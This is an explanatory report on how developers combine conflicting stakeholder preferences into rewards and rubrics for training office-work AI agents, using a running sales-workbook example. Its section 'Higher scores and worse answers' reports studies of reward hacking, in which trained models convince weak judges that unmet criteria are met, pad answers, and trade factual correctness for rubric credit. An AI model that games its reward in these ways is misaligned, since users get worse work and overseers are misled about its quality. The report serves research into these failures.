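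Another control separated authority from seniority. The researchers gave the most authority to the users with the most junior job titles and told the models that authority came from owning the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points. This is encouraging for companies that want an intern to have the final say over her own project, although the users were simulated and the rules were unusually clear. Yang and colleagues describe the fixed hierarchy as a feature of the test, not a recommendation, and leave the harder problem of combining preferences without such rules to future work.

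### Accuracy against a worker's enjoyment

A person with authority still has to decide how much other people's interests count. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 study of this decision, in which 800 people recruited online in the United States played managers assigning each task to a human worker or an AI. They saw how much more or less accurate the human would be, from −35 to 35 points, and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with her usual work, from −100 to 100.

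In the first experiment, 200 participants each made 63 such decisions. The researchers fitted this formula to their choices:

P(assign to the human) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · accuracy difference + b₂ · enjoyment)

The ratio b₁/b₂, the number of enjoyment points that offset one point of accuracy, was 3.46, so participants would typically give up 10 points of accuracy for about 35 points of enjoyment. They gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant task than to giving her a pleasant one. It took 3.0 points of enjoyment to offset a point of accuracy when she would enjoy the task less than her usual work, and 4.1 when she would enjoy it more.

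The other 600 participants also saw whether a task had low, medium or high stakes. The ratio rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. If the AI is 10 points more accurate but the human would enjoy the task 40 points more than her usual work, the human would tend to get the task at low stakes and the AI at high stakes, with medium stakes close to an even split. This leaves aside any general preference for people or machines.

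The changes in these ratios are more informative than their levels. Enjoyment and accuracy have no common unit, so a ratio of 3.46 does not show that people care three and a half times as much about accuracy. But the scales stayed the same when the stakes changed, so the rise suggests that people gave accuracy more weight relative to enjoyment. The participants were not real managers, and nobody had to do the tasks they assigned.

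Collins and colleagues then gave the same decisions to 21 language models, 40 times each. Without information about stakes, eight models had significantly higher ratios than people and five had significantly lower ones. All 21 gave accuracy more relative weight as the stakes rose, but most changed far more than people did. Between low and high stakes, the ratio rose by 3.2 for people and by a median of 18.1 for the models. At low stakes, 17 models gave enjoyment more relative weight than people did, and at high stakes 19 gave it less. Five models never assigned a high-stakes task to the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment.

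A company that lets a model assign work therefore also lets it determine how much the workers' experience matters, unless someone gives it an explicit rule. That weight can change a good deal with the model, even between models from the same developer, and with a single word about the stakes.

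## What one numerical reward can and cannot express

Suppose the analyst, the manager and the auditor have agreed on a compromise, by whatever rule. The developer still has to turn it into a single numerical reward. If the compromise is always to deliver workbook B, the developer can simply assign a reward of 1 to B and 0 to everything else. Some other compromises cannot be expressed by any single numerical reward.

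### Three ways to define a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks a reward can express. In their model, an agent moves through a finite number of states and picks an action in each. The reward is a Markov reward, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. A policy's value is the total reward the agent can expect by following it from the start, with later rewards discounted.

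A designer can define a task in this model in three ways:

- as a set of acceptable policies
- as an ordering of policies, with some better than others
- as an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty"

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies all have the same value and every other policy has a lower value. It expresses an ordering of policies if their values follow that ordering, and an ordering of trajectories if their total rewards do. Abel and colleagues prove that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

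Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, and an acceptable agent takes a different action in each state. Suppose the agent visits the first state and then the second, whichever actions it takes. Action 1 earns x₁ in the first state and y₁ in the second, and action 2 earns x₂ and y₂.

| Action in first state | Action in second state | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
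| 1 | 2 | Yes | x₁ + y₂ |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | x₂ + y₁ |
| 1 | 1 | No | x₁ + y₁ |
| 2 | 2 | No | x₂ + y₂ |

The two acceptable totals and the two unacceptable totals have the same sum, x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂. The acceptable totals therefore can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones, and if they tie for highest, all four totals are equal.

The same arithmetic applies to consistency. Suppose an agent may write dates with the day first or the month first, as long as both sheets of a workbook match. A separate reward for each sheet can't teach the agent to make them match, because the right choice on the second sheet depends on the format used in the first.

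Sometimes a reward can rank acceptable policies above the rest only by ranking some acceptable policies above others. Suppose a workbook must explain its method on at least one of two sheets. A reward of 1 per explained sheet ranks all three acceptable combinations above the unacceptable one, but it also ranks explaining both sheets above explaining just one. Abel and colleagues use a task of this form to show that a Markov reward sometimes can't give all acceptable policies equal value while ranking them above the rest.

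They also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed with a single reward, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random and the environments tiny, these results are weak evidence of how often this happens in office work.

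A developer can use linear programming to check whether a reward can express a particular task. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the task becomes a list of linear inequalities, and the program either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But the list can be very long, since three actions in each of twenty states allow about 3.5 billion policies. The developer must also know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both, which can be a problem for a developer training one agent for many companies.

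The restriction to Markov rewards is less serious than it sounds for a typical work agent, because a language model's state includes the text it has written so far. The verifier also usually scores the finished workbook, so the verifier can compare the dates on both sheets. The restriction still matters when a requirement covers several jobs and the agent has no record of the earlier ones, as with "use last month's layout".

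### A fair lottery over workbooks

Even a reward on the whole finished workbook can't express every compromise. Suppose the company wants to make the lowest expected rating as high as possible. Always delivering B achieves 4 and a coin toss between A and C achieves 5, but another lottery does better. If the agent delivers A with probability 43/108, B with 37/108 and C with 28/108, the expected ratings are

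- Analyst: (43 × 10 + 37 × 5 + 28 × 1)/108 = 643/108
- Manager: (43 × 2 + 37 × 9 + 28 × 8)/108 = 643/108
- Auditor: (43 × 5 + 37 × 4 + 28 × 10)/108 = 643/108

or about 5.95 each. No other lottery does as well for whoever does worst. To see why no lottery can exceed 5.95, give the analyst, manager and auditor weights of 41/108, 34/108 and 33/108. Each workbook then has a weighted average rating of 5.95, so every lottery does too, and the lowest of three ratings can't exceed their weighted average.

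Let the workbooks earn rewards r_A, r_B and r_C, and let the agent produce them with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. The expected reward is

p_A·r_A + p_B·r_B + p_C·r_C

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities. If one workbook has a higher reward than the others, the optimal policy is to produce that one every time. The lottery is optimal only if all three have the same reward, but then always producing C is optimal as well. Therefore, no reward on the results can make this lottery the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a similar example from rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move a third of the time the only optimal policy.

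A penalty for leaving the reference policy changes this, because the penalty isn't linear in the probabilities. Under the formula for its optimum, the developer can get any mixture of results that the original model sometimes produces by setting

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

If the original model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, B needs a bonus of about 0.77β over A, and C needs about 1.18β. Failures must earn much less than A, B or C. The bonuses must be precise. At β = 0.01 they are 0.0077 and 0.0118, and setting C's reward 0.01 too high would multiply its odds relative to A by 2.7. The bonuses also depend on the original model's probabilities, which differ from task to task.

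The lottery is fair only over many jobs, because somebody would rate any single workbook 4 or less. Over a year of independent monthly draws, the analyst's average rating would typically fall within about a point of 5.95. If the company drew once and kept that format, she would have a 26% chance of getting C every time. The calculation also ignores the inconvenience of a changing layout.

### Why only weighted sums work

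Skalse and Abate prove a more general limit. Each stakeholder i has a Markov reward Rᵢ, and Jᵢ is the discounted total of that reward that a policy can expect. A compromise is any rule that ranks policies by J₁ to Jₖ. If a single Markov reward can produce the same ranking, then so can a weighted sum of the individual rewards:

R = w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + … + wₖ·Rₖ

Each Jᵢ is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, and so is the total from the single reward. So if that total depends only on the Jᵢ, it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant. This is close to Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities, but the proof can use only the probability distributions that a policy can produce.

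Apart from trivial cases, the result rules out several reasonable compromises. A single Markov reward can't rank policies by how the worst-off stakeholder does, or by how many stakeholders reach a set level. It also can't express a rule that puts the auditor first until she reaches a set level and then maximises the manager's total, or one that uses the manager's interests only to break ties between policies that are equally good for the auditor.

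These conclusions depend on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including random ones. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect ones correctly. A reward that only has to make one policy best can do so for any policy that makes a fixed choice in each state, by giving 0 for the intended action and −1 for every other. This is enough for a company that has settled on B. Skalse and Abate also assume that all stakeholders discount the future equally, and they leave open how much a company would lose by using the best available approximation.

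*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a result by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent a preference between policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same step in front of two prospects shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If a company ranks B above A and C, preferring either the lottery or the coin toss to B violates independence, one of the standard axioms.

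### Stakeholders who discount the future differently

Even a weighted sum can fail when stakeholders discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with a person torn between work and play, but the numbers also fit an office. Suppose that each month an agent can either make a quick fix, worth 0.5 to the manager, or do maintenance, worth 0.3 to the analyst. The manager counts each month half as much as the one before, while the analyst counts it nine tenths as much. Adding up their values gives:

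| Plan | Total value |
|---|---:|
| Always make quick fixes | 1.00 |
| Always do maintenance | 3.00 |
| One quick fix, then maintenance | 3.20 |
| Two quick fixes, then maintenance | 3.18 |

The best plan is one quick fix followed by maintenance forever. But the same table applies every month, so the agent keeps making quick fixes and putting off maintenance, which is the worst plan in the table.

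Pitis proves that this problem is general. He starts from Harsanyi's assumptions and adds dynamic consistency, which means that today's preferences about tomorrow's choice match tomorrow's preferences. Finally, the rule has to handle any combination of individual preferences and give everyone some influence. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is then a weighted sum with fixed weights wᵢ. Consistency over time requires

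wᵢ·γᵢ = wᵢ·γ

for every stakeholder, where γᵢ is her discount factor and γ is the group's. Since no weight is zero, everyone's discount factor must equal the group's. If people really do discount differently, no rule meets all the conditions.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each month, the agent multiplies each stakeholder's weight by her discount factor. In the second month, the manager's weight is 0.5 and the analyst's is 0.9. Maintenance from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while another quick fix followed by maintenance is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent sticks to its plan. It only needs to store one extra number per stakeholder.

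The less patient person loses influence over time. After ten months, the manager's weight is about 0.001 and the analyst's is 0.35, so a quick fix that the manager urgently wants that month gets almost no weight. The first month's preferences govern all later months, even if a new manager has arrived since. Pitis suggests resetting the weights periodically or gradually replacing old preferences with new ones. In his simulation of changing preferences, gradual replacement gave the first month's decision maker 3.198 of a possible 3.200 and still let later preferences take over. Both remedies give up some consistency. Pitis also doesn't settle what the group's own discount factor should be, which he treats as a question of values rather than mathematics.

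Many training tasks avoid this problem because they consist of one job with one reward at the end. It matters more for an agent that maintains a workbook or program for years. The impossibility disappears if the employer sets one discount rate for the work and applies it to everyone's interests.

### Keeping a record

Pitis's weights are one way to add history to the state. A reward machine, a small program that tracks the agent's progress, is another. It makes the reward for a sub-task depend on what came before. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses one in a simulated office, where an agent must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order and receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as it reaches them.

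A record could also replace the lottery over workbooks. If the agent delivers A five times a year, B four times and C three times, the average ratings are 6.08 for the analyst, 5.83 for the manager and 5.92 for the auditor. The company could reward each complete year by its lowest total rating, which would make this schedule optimal without randomness. This aim differs slightly from the lottery's because it protects the person whose actual total for the year is lowest, rather than the person whose expected rating is lowest.

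However, training gets harder because the agent receives one reward for twelve workbooks, with little indication of which choices helped. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially. With three options each month, there are 531,441 possible histories over a year, although the agent only needs to know how often it has delivered each workbook.

### Keeping the scores separate

Developers can also store a vector of rewards, with one number for each stakeholder. They could then train several policies with different trade-offs and let the company choose between them. This preserves information that a single score would lose, and the company can change the trade-off later without collecting new ratings. But someone has to score every attempt for each stakeholder, and training several policies takes more computation than training one. The vector doesn't determine the choice between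 A, B and C either.

To get a single policy, developers can maximise a non-linear function U of the stakeholders' averages directly. Skalse and Abate point out that this is possible whenever U is smooth. If θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, the chain rule gives

∂U/∂θ = Σ (∂U/∂Jᵢ)·(∂Jᵢ/∂θ)

Each training step therefore uses a weighted sum, but the weights change as the averages change. If the agent always delivers B and U is close to the lowest average, most of the weight goes to the auditor, and training makes C more likely. If the analyst then becomes the worst off, the weight shifts to her, which cannot happen with a fixed set of weights.

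Skalse and Abate only outline this method. To use it, a developer needs good estimates of everyone's average over many jobs and must decide which jobs to include. That choice matters because an analyst who gets bad workbooks from the agent gains nothing when it raises the average by pleasing analysts in other offices.

The smooth substitute for the minimum also needs care. Skalse and Abate suggest

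Σ Jᵢ·exp(−α·Jᵢ) / Σ exp(−α·Jᵢ)

which approaches the lowest average as α grows. With α = 1 and B's ratings of 5, 9 and 4, it gives 4.29. If the manager's rating rises from 9 to 9.5 and nothing else changes, the result falls slightly, so training would have a small incentive to make the manager worse off.

### Training to meet thresholds

A company might only want every stakeholder to get something good enough. A reward can easily express this for individual results by giving a workbook 1 if nobody rates it below 4 and 0 otherwise. Of the three workbooks, only B passes. Skalse and Abate's limit applies to thresholds on averages, such as requiring the analyst's ratings to average at least 4 over the year.

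Yu, Wu and Ke (2026), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, build training around such thresholds. Pass-or-fail tests define success, and numerical measures guide the agent until it gets there. The method compares two attempts as follows:

1. If both pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass the same number, the method goes through the tests from the one with the lowest past pass rate upwards, and the first test that only one attempt passes decides.
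4. If that doesn't separate them, the numerical measures decide, starting with the one that past attempts have improved least.

The method then fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and divides the resulting score into rewards for individual steps. The designer doesn't have to choose weights, but the agent still learns from a single numerical reward.

Yu, Wu and Ke tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to run fast while keeping its body upright and high enough off the ground. A robot trained on the standard hand-designed reward ran upright but too low. The robot trained with the test-driven method ran just as fast and met both posture requirements, although its performance was less steady. Learning was slower at first because the method also had to learn the reward. With PPO, a training algorithm also used for language models, the method matched hand-designed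 rewards on some tasks and fell well short on others.

How well this would work for office tasks is unknown, and it depends on thresholds that the agent can meet. Suppose each of the three stakeholders requires a rating of at least 5. Then A, B and C each pass two tests and no workbook passes all three, so the third rule ranks them using past pass rates. Of the original model's attempts, 70% pass the analyst's test, 60% the auditor's and 30% the manager's. A ranks last because it fails the manager's test, which has the lowest pass rate. B fails the auditor's test and ranks second, and C fails the analyst's and ranks first. But as training makes C more common, the agent comes to fail the analyst's test most often, and C drops to last place.

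## How rubrics handle criteria that pull apart

Developers often use a rubric to produce the single score required for training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a person or model uses to score a result. It can cover qualities that a pass-or-fail test misses, and unlike a fitted reward model, it makes the criteria and their weights explicit. But stakeholders who want different workbooks will usually want different weights too.

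### From criteria to a reward

Someone, increasingly a language model, writes criteria for the task and gives each a weight. The agent makes several attempts, and a judge, usually another language model, marks every attempt on every criterion, although a program can mark the exact ones. If w_k is the weight of criterion k, and m_k(y) is 1 when result y meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R(y) = Σ w_k·m_k(y) / Σ w_k

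Training then reinforces the attempts with higher rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also allows criteria that describe faults, and adds a criterion's weight to the score when the result avoids the fault. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for scoring with rubrics, instead subtracts the weight when the fault is present and raises negative totals to 0. Both methods rank results in the same order, except that results with negative totals tie at 0 in *Autorubric*.

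Suppose the rubric for the sales workbook has three criteria: editable, quick to read and traceable. Workbook A, with live formulas, is editable and traceable. The dashboard, B, is editable and quick to read. C, with fixed values and a change log, is quick to read and traceable.

| Weights (editable, quick to read, traceable) | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 7/9 | 6/9 | 5/9 |
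| 4, 3, 2 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6/9 | 5/9 | 7/9 |

Each workbook fails one criterion, so the workbook that fails the lowest-weighted criterion wins. The judge's marks are the same in every row, so the weights determine which one wins, regardless of who set them.

The analyst could defend weights of 4, 2, 3, which reproduce her ranking of A, B, C. The auditor could defend 2, 3, 4, which reproduces C, A, B. The manager's ranking of B, C, A requires 3, 4, 2. If the company averages the three sets, every weight is 3 and the workbooks tie again.

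Small differences in weight can matter as much as large ones because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In a group of four A's and four B's, each A gets a signal of about +1 and each B about −1, whether their rewards differ by a ninth or by a thousandth.

The wording of the criteria also affects how much each quality counts. If the writer splits traceability into two criteria that A and C both meet, equal weights give A and C 3/4 and B only 1/2. Traceability then counts twice as much as each of the other qualities, even if nobody decided that it should.

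### Keeping requirements out of the sum

A weighted sum lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) limits this by marking some criteria as essential. A result that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets a reward of 0, however well it does on the rest.

Making a criterion essential suits real duties, such as showing investors every correction. It doesn't help much with preference conflict, because stakeholders then disagree about which criteria are essential instead of how to weight them. If the company makes traceability essential, workbook B gets 0, and if it makes editability essential, workbook C does. If every stakeholder's favourite criterion becomes essential, all three workbooks get 0.

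How a developer combines the criteria can matter more than how they are weighted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared ways of combining the same criteria. Every alternative to adding up separate marks made the trained model's answers more appropriate. Changing the weights, adding a KL penalty and shortening the length limit did not stop the decline in appropriateness. But merging everything into a single mark gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of the groups, which left those groups with no training signal.

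*Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates required tests from graded quality criteria for office work. A result passes or fails each test, but it can fail, partly meet or fully meet each criterion. Language models draft the tests and criteria from the task and a few initial attempts, then attach to each one a stored check that must return its evidence. For a weekly report, a check might recalculate a completion rate from the source rows and record that the rate should be 78% but the report gives 92%.

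The system tries these checks on examples designed to be correct, wrong or borderline. It accepts a repair to a check only if it fixes an error without causing any example already judged correctly to be misjudged. It then freezes the checks while the agent works, so that changing the standard can't improve the score. However, language models supply the answers treated as correct for these examples, so the system can preserve a mistaken judgment.

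Feng and colleagues keep the marks separate and never use them to train the model. The agent uses the checks to decide what to revise, and three model judges rank the resulting candidates. A candidate replaces the agent's plain attempt only if it ranks higher and fails no test that the plain attempt passed.

On a benchmark of 50 office tasks, this raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs from 45% to 54%. On a second benchmark, of 104 tasks in simulated environments, the share rose from 78.4% to 83.7%. Average scores rose by about two points out of 100 on the second benchmark and about one point on the office tasks, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The system also makes many more model calls than a plain attempt, and Feng and colleagues do not compare the two using equal compute.

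Ranking candidates by the share of frozen criteria they passed did not reverse the order given by the benchmark's own grader for 82.3% of pairs in the first benchmark and 80.5% in the second. This measure is generous because it doesn't count ties as reversals. Each grader gives only one score per result, so agreement with it doesn't show that an analyst and an auditor would agree with each other.

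For the sales workbook, matching totals would be a test, while editability, speed of reading and traceability would be graded qualities. The three model judges would then choose between A, B and C. If the company made all three qualities into tests, no alternative could replace the agent's plain attempt, whichever workbook that was, because each workbook passes a test that each of the others fails.

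### Keeping what models agree on

Another approach is to use only the criteria or scores on which several models agree. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this for medical questions in *ConRub-Med*. Three language models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria per question. A fourth model removed errors and grouped criteria with the same meaning, and a criterion was kept only if all of the first three had proposed it. Each final rubric contained up to ten of these criteria and two general ones, all weighted equally.

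Two medical experts, who did not know where the criteria came from, examined rubrics for 17 questions. Both rated 99.3% of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the criteria from a single model. A small model trained on consensus rubrics scored 32.7 on a hard set of health questions, while models trained on one writer's rubrics scored 23.6 to 26.0. But it scored 45.3 on a test of following instructions, while the others scored 80.6 to 82.8. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for part of these differences.

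The full method also subtracts credit for false statements and has a judge compare attempts when a whole group earns the same reward. These additions raised the two scores to 39.0 and 74.7. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. In 847 tied groups, each divided into four pairs, only 120 pairs (about 3.5%) produced a choice that counted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity can exclude useful criteria that only one or two models propose.

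Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) filter attempts instead of criteria in *Judging the Judges*. They first trained the same small model with each of five judges, using identical rubrics. Its scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with doctors' criteria, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, up from 0.257 before training.

The RaRE method uses two judges that rate each attempt from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric, and it gives more weight to the more certain rating. If the ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, RaRE replaces the attempt's reward with the average reward of the remaining attempts in the group, which makes the attempt's training signal zero.

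| Field | Disagreement threshold | Best single judge | RaRE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 30% of the scale | 0.339 | 0.364 |
| Science | 40% of the scale | 0.406 | 0.412 |

The gain in science was not statistically significant across five training runs. In medicine, a test of different thresholds with another pair of judges gave erratic results. The score was 0.314 with no attempts dropped, 0.273 with about 2% dropped, and 0.330 with about 5% dropped. It is hard to see why dropping the 2% with the worst disagreement should hurt and dropping slightly more should help, so the best threshold may partly reflect luck.

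### When the disagreement is legitimate

Disagreement between judge models does not show that people would disagree about the same answers. Two models can disagree because one misreads the answer, rates more generously or interprets a vague criterion differently. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models mark 931 criteria for each of three research assistants, and the models gave the same mark 78.5% of the time. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis but only 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing items. Models with similar training may also agree where people don't, and an instruction to score a workbook for "a finance team" does not specify whose work matters more.

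Filtering is sensible if the disagreement comes from mistakes, but suppose RaRE's two judges accurately represented the analyst and the auditor. Their ratings differ by half the scale for workbook A and by nine tenths for C, so RaRE would drop both. It would keep B, which they rate 5 and 4. In a group containing all three workbooks and a failure that both judges rate 0, only B would get a positive signal. Yet B has the lowest average rating of the three workbooks, 4.5 against 7.5 for A and 5.5 for C. The filter would train the agent to make the workbook they disagree about least, even though each of them prefers another.

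Consensus rubrics have a similar problem. If only the analyst proposed editability, only the manager proposed speed of reading and only the auditor proposed traceability, a rule requiring unanimous support would discard all three criteria. Only the requirement that the totals match would remain, so A, B and C would tie, as they did under the original verifier.

Liu and colleagues see this kind of danger even among models, since the filter could remove an attempt because one judge correctly noticed a safety problem. A company could reduce the danger by setting contested attempts aside for people to examine. If an auditor finds that one judge misread the log, the company can correct the mark. If the analyst and the auditor both stand by their ratings, more careful judging won't help, and the company needs an aggregation rule.

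### When criteria cancel

A rubric can also contain both sides of a disagreement. The analyst may want totals that update when the source files change, while the auditor may want totals that stay fixed after sign-off. If the two criteria have equal weight and every workbook meets exactly one of them, every workbook gets the same credit from the pair, so the agent has no reason to favor either preference.

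*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting loss of signal "criterion collapse". It describes a case in which a model had to decide whether a video clip contained a humorous punchline, and the correct answer was no. Another model, which wrote new criteria during training, first produced two that rewarded arguments for the correct answer. It later added copies of both with negative weights, which cancelled the points the originals gave.

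Three of the eight attempts met both original criteria and no others. They should have earned a positive signal of about +1.11 each, but the copies reduced it to 0. Two other attempts got +1.08 for partly meeting older criteria that wrongly assumed the clip was funny. Without the copies, their signal would have been −0.79. So the cancellation weakened the training and also made the choice of which attempts to reinforce depend on an error elsewhere in the rubric.

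Ong and colleagues also object that the redundant criteria increase the total by which the score is divided. This has little effect with GRPO, which rescales the rewards, but it matters more when the reward includes another term, such as a length penalty. They illustrate the collapse with one case and do not report how often it occurs. In that case, the conflict came from a model's faulty criteria, but criteria from stakeholders with opposite wishes would cancel in the same way.

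Criteria can also conflict within one attempt without their scores cancelling out. With weights of 4, 2 and 3, workbook C scores below the average of the three workbooks, so training makes everything in C less likely, including the change log that earned it credit for traceability. *CoCA* (2026) reports that the overall signal often mismatches the credit for a criterion in this way. Its method assigns each criterion's credit to the parts of the text most relevant to that criterion. This could preserve the change log, but the developer would still have to choose the weights.

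### Higher scores and worse answers

Agents can exploit a rubric by persuading the judge that they have met a criterion when they haven't, or by meeting the criteria while making the result worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by training a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a stronger one. Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' scores.

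In medicine, with the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria (by weight) early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made much the same errors. They often accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

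The second problem remained even with the stronger judge. When the three checking models compared answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer over the original model's for 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answer for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

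Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those penalising faults or requiring a fact check carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational and relies on models' judgements of the trained answers. Some of the fall in conciseness could also be a matter of taste, since one reader may welcome detail that another finds tedious, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to taste.

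Training also lengthened answers in other experiments. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training with one judge raised the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from about 4% to 97%. With a different judge, an explicit length penalty cut the average answer by about half without lowering its score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge and found that a small model discovered them sooner when they were closely connected with real quality. Such biases may be hard to notice because the answers improve at first as the score rises.

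In the workbook example, the easiest way to earn the full reward of 1 is to combine live formulas, a dashboard, a locked copy and a change log in one file. The rubric doesn't account for the file's upkeep, so the agent would appear to have resolved the conflict while adding work for all three people.

### Weights that people can dispute

Despite these problems, rubrics have an advantage over a single overall score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that agents find loopholes when developers compress a complex aim into one number, and that explicit criteria close some of them. The weighted sum still compresses the criteria, but developers can still inspect the separate marks.

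If the company uses weights of 4, 3 and 2, the auditor can see that traceability has the lowest weight and ask who decided that. The company can then apply her weights of 2, 3 and 4 to the same marks, without any new judgments, and see that the choice changes from B to C. If the company used a reward model fitted to pooled choices instead, she would have no particular number to challenge.

Separate marks also show where the disagreement lies. If the analyst and the auditor agree that C is traceable but not editable, their disagreement is over weights. If they disagree about whether C is traceable, they may need a clearer definition of "traceable". Rao and Callison-Burch recommend measuring agreement on each criterion for this reason, and their toolkit requires the judge to explain every mark. They caution that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact, so it can't replace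 human review.

Visible criteria are useful only if someone reads them. Zhu and colleagues' training set contains 49,046 criteria written for particular questions, and their experts checked the criteria for 17 of those questions. No company could ask its staff to debate every weight in a set that large, but it could ask them to debate the weights for a workbook they will use every month. When staff don't all need the same file, a developer could learn a separate rubric for each person.

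## Adapting the agent to each person

If the analyst, the manager and the auditor can each have their own file, most of the conflict over the sales workbook disappears. The analyst gets live formulas (A), the manager gets the dashboard (B) and the auditor gets fixed values with a change log (C). They rate these versions at 10, 9 and 10, an average of 9.67. If they have to share one workbook, C has the highest average rating, at 6.33.

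### What separate versions are worth

Separate versions raise the three ratings by ten points in total, and nine of them go to the analyst, who rates C at 1. The manager gains one point, and the auditor gains nothing because C was already her favourite. A company can therefore get most of the benefit from two versions, one for the analyst and one for the manager and auditor.

| Versions produced | Analyst | Manager | Auditor | Average |
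|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C for everyone | 1 | 8 | 10 | 6.33 |
| A and C | 10 | 8 | 10 | 9.33 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9.67 |

Each version also needs upkeep. If maintaining the dashboard lowers the staff's total rating by more than one point, the company should drop it. The files can also become inconsistent. If someone corrects a sale in the analyst's file after the auditor has locked hers, the company has two different totals for the same month. Preventing this requires a common data source and a check across all versions, and the ratings in the table don't account for that work.

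The gain disappears if everyone must use the same file, for example because the company approves only one official workbook. The company then needs a rule for choosing that file.

To produce the right version, the agent has to know what each person wants. Suppose it picks a person's favourite with probability q and otherwise delivers one of the other two at random. The average rating is then

9.67q + 4.17(1 − q)

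which exceeds 6.33 once q passes 0.39. Guessing blindly would be right a third of the time, so even rather poor knowledge of people's preferences beats the best shared workbook, before counting upkeep.

### Stating a preference

The simplest way to give the agent this knowledge is to put the person's preference in its instructions. The policy becomes π(y | x, p), where x is the task and p is the stated preference, and the reward becomes r(y, x, p). The same workbook can then receive a high reward when the auditor makes the request and a low one when the analyst does. The three stakeholders' pooled choices form a cycle, but each person's ranking is consistent, so a reward model that takes p as an input can represent all three rankings.

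Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained an agent to follow individual preferences about how it asks questions. They started from detailed software and research tasks and had a model rewrite them as vague requests. The software requests shrank from an average of 194 words to 11. A language model then played the user, who knew the full request and had one of 20 preferences, such as answering only multiple-choice questions. The reward had three parts:

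- The task reward measured whether the agent got the right answer.
- The effort reward added 0.05 if the user could answer every question from the full request. It subtracted 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that required extra work, such as reading code.
- The preference reward added 0.05 if the agent followed the user's preference and subtracted a penalty for each violation.

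The table shows results out of 100 for one kind of task, finding the parts of a program that need to change.

| Agent | Task performance | Sessions with low user effort | Preference followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences, and the extra rewards reversed this with almost no loss in task performance. Across both kinds of task and all three measures, the full reward raised the average score from 45.3 to 62.0. Two of the three measures concern the questions, so the 16.7-point gain does not reflect the quality of the work alone.

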